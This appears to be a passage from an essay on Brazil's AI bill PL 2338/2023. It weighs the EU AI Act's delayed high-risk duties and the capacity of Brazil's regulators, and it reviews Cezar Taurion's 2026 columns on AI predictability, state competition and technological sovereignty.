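When the Senate approved its text, the EU AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Technical standards were late, and several countries had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the law.

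Opponents of the Brazilian bill can fairly say that Europe found its own model harder to apply than it expected. But the delay is better evidence for the worry about capacity to enforce than for the worry about cost, because Europe was not ready even with richer regulators than Brazil's. Europe also kept the high-risk class and the main duties, so deleting them from the Brazilian bill would not be following Europe.

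The new dates weaken another objection, that Brazil would be a test case for unproven rules. Most of the Senate text would take effect two years after publication. If Brazil published the law in mid-2027, its duties for high-risk systems would start in mid-2029, when Brazilian regulators could learn from about 18 months of European experience with recruitment software. They could copy the standards that work, if the ANPD has enough staff time to study them.

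European leaders are also paying more attention to what they might gain from AI. Folha de S.Paulo's *Governos ficam para trás com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article, describes a private meeting near Brussels that September. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and senior officials met there to prepare their priorities for the coming year. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's new AI envoy and the chairman of Siemens, presented ways for Europe to profit from AI, while others raised its risks. The article calls the gap between the technology and public policy one of the widest ever. Such a gap is a reason to act quickly, but also to let regulators update the rules without waiting for Congress, which again requires regulators who can keep up with the technology.

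### Taurion's columns of 2026

Taurion's known columns from this period approach the subject differently, and none takes a position for or against PL 2338/2023. His other articles may, since he had published 236 on the technology site iMasters alone by July 2026.

In his 22 June column on iMasters, Taurion wrote that stability and predictability matter as much as performance once language models become critical infrastructure. Companies, researchers and governments need to trust that the technology they build on will stay available under fairly stable rules. He was thinking of American companies and the American government, but the argument also applies in Brazil, where startups have spent more than three years not knowing which version of the bill they will have to obey. Congress could provide predictability by either passing the bill or dropping it, and Taurion does not say in the column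 which he prefers.

He went further on 1 July in *A corrida da IA mudou de fase* (2026), also on iMasters. He argued that AI is becoming a contest between states as well as companies. He finds comparisons with the Manhattan Project revealing because they rest on the assumption that a strategic technology need not be available to everyone on the same terms, though he does not think AI is equivalent to a nuclear weapon. He asks who decides which capabilities reach the market, by what criteria, and who oversees decisions that mix commercial interests with national security.

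These questions are about regulation, although Taurion does not present them that way. He accepts that increasingly capable models carry real risks. His emphasis was different in April 2022, when he wrote that we had far more to fear from humans who do not think than from intelligent machines. The two views are compatible, since people decide how to use the models, but the later column gives more support to the idea that someone should supervise the technology. His question about who checks the decision-makers applies to Brazil's regulators as much as to Washington's.

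His worry about Brazil has changed less. In 2015 he feared that the country would go on exporting commodities while others built the knowledge economy. In 2026 he fears that it will depend on other countries' rules, prices and decisions, because it makes no advanced chips or frontier models and relies heavily on foreign computing infrastructure. He thinks sovereignty means reducing critical dependencies rather than doing everything alone. He does not want Brazil to compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and instead recommends more research, trained people and domestic computing power, support for local companies, and applications that solve Brazilian problems.

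Others made similar arguments around the election. Xavier (2026), in *Política de IA não pode se limitar à regulação*, wants governments to combine the protection of rights with infrastructure, data, training and technological capacity. Da Hora (2026), in *A IA brasileira não começa do zero, mas precisa de direção*, argues that the next government should make the existing pieces of AI policy work together rather than invent a new policy. Da Hora's argument is close to Taurion's complaint in June that Brazil has a strategy but has yet to show that it can carry it out.

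He made that complaint about the national AI plan, but it is also the best argument in his columns for caution about the SIA. The people who could test a hospital's diagnostic software for the ANPD are also the people he wants in Brazilian laboratories and startups, and private companies can usually pay them more. Training more of them would help both the ANPD and these other employers, but it would take years, which is a reason to start before the law takes effect.
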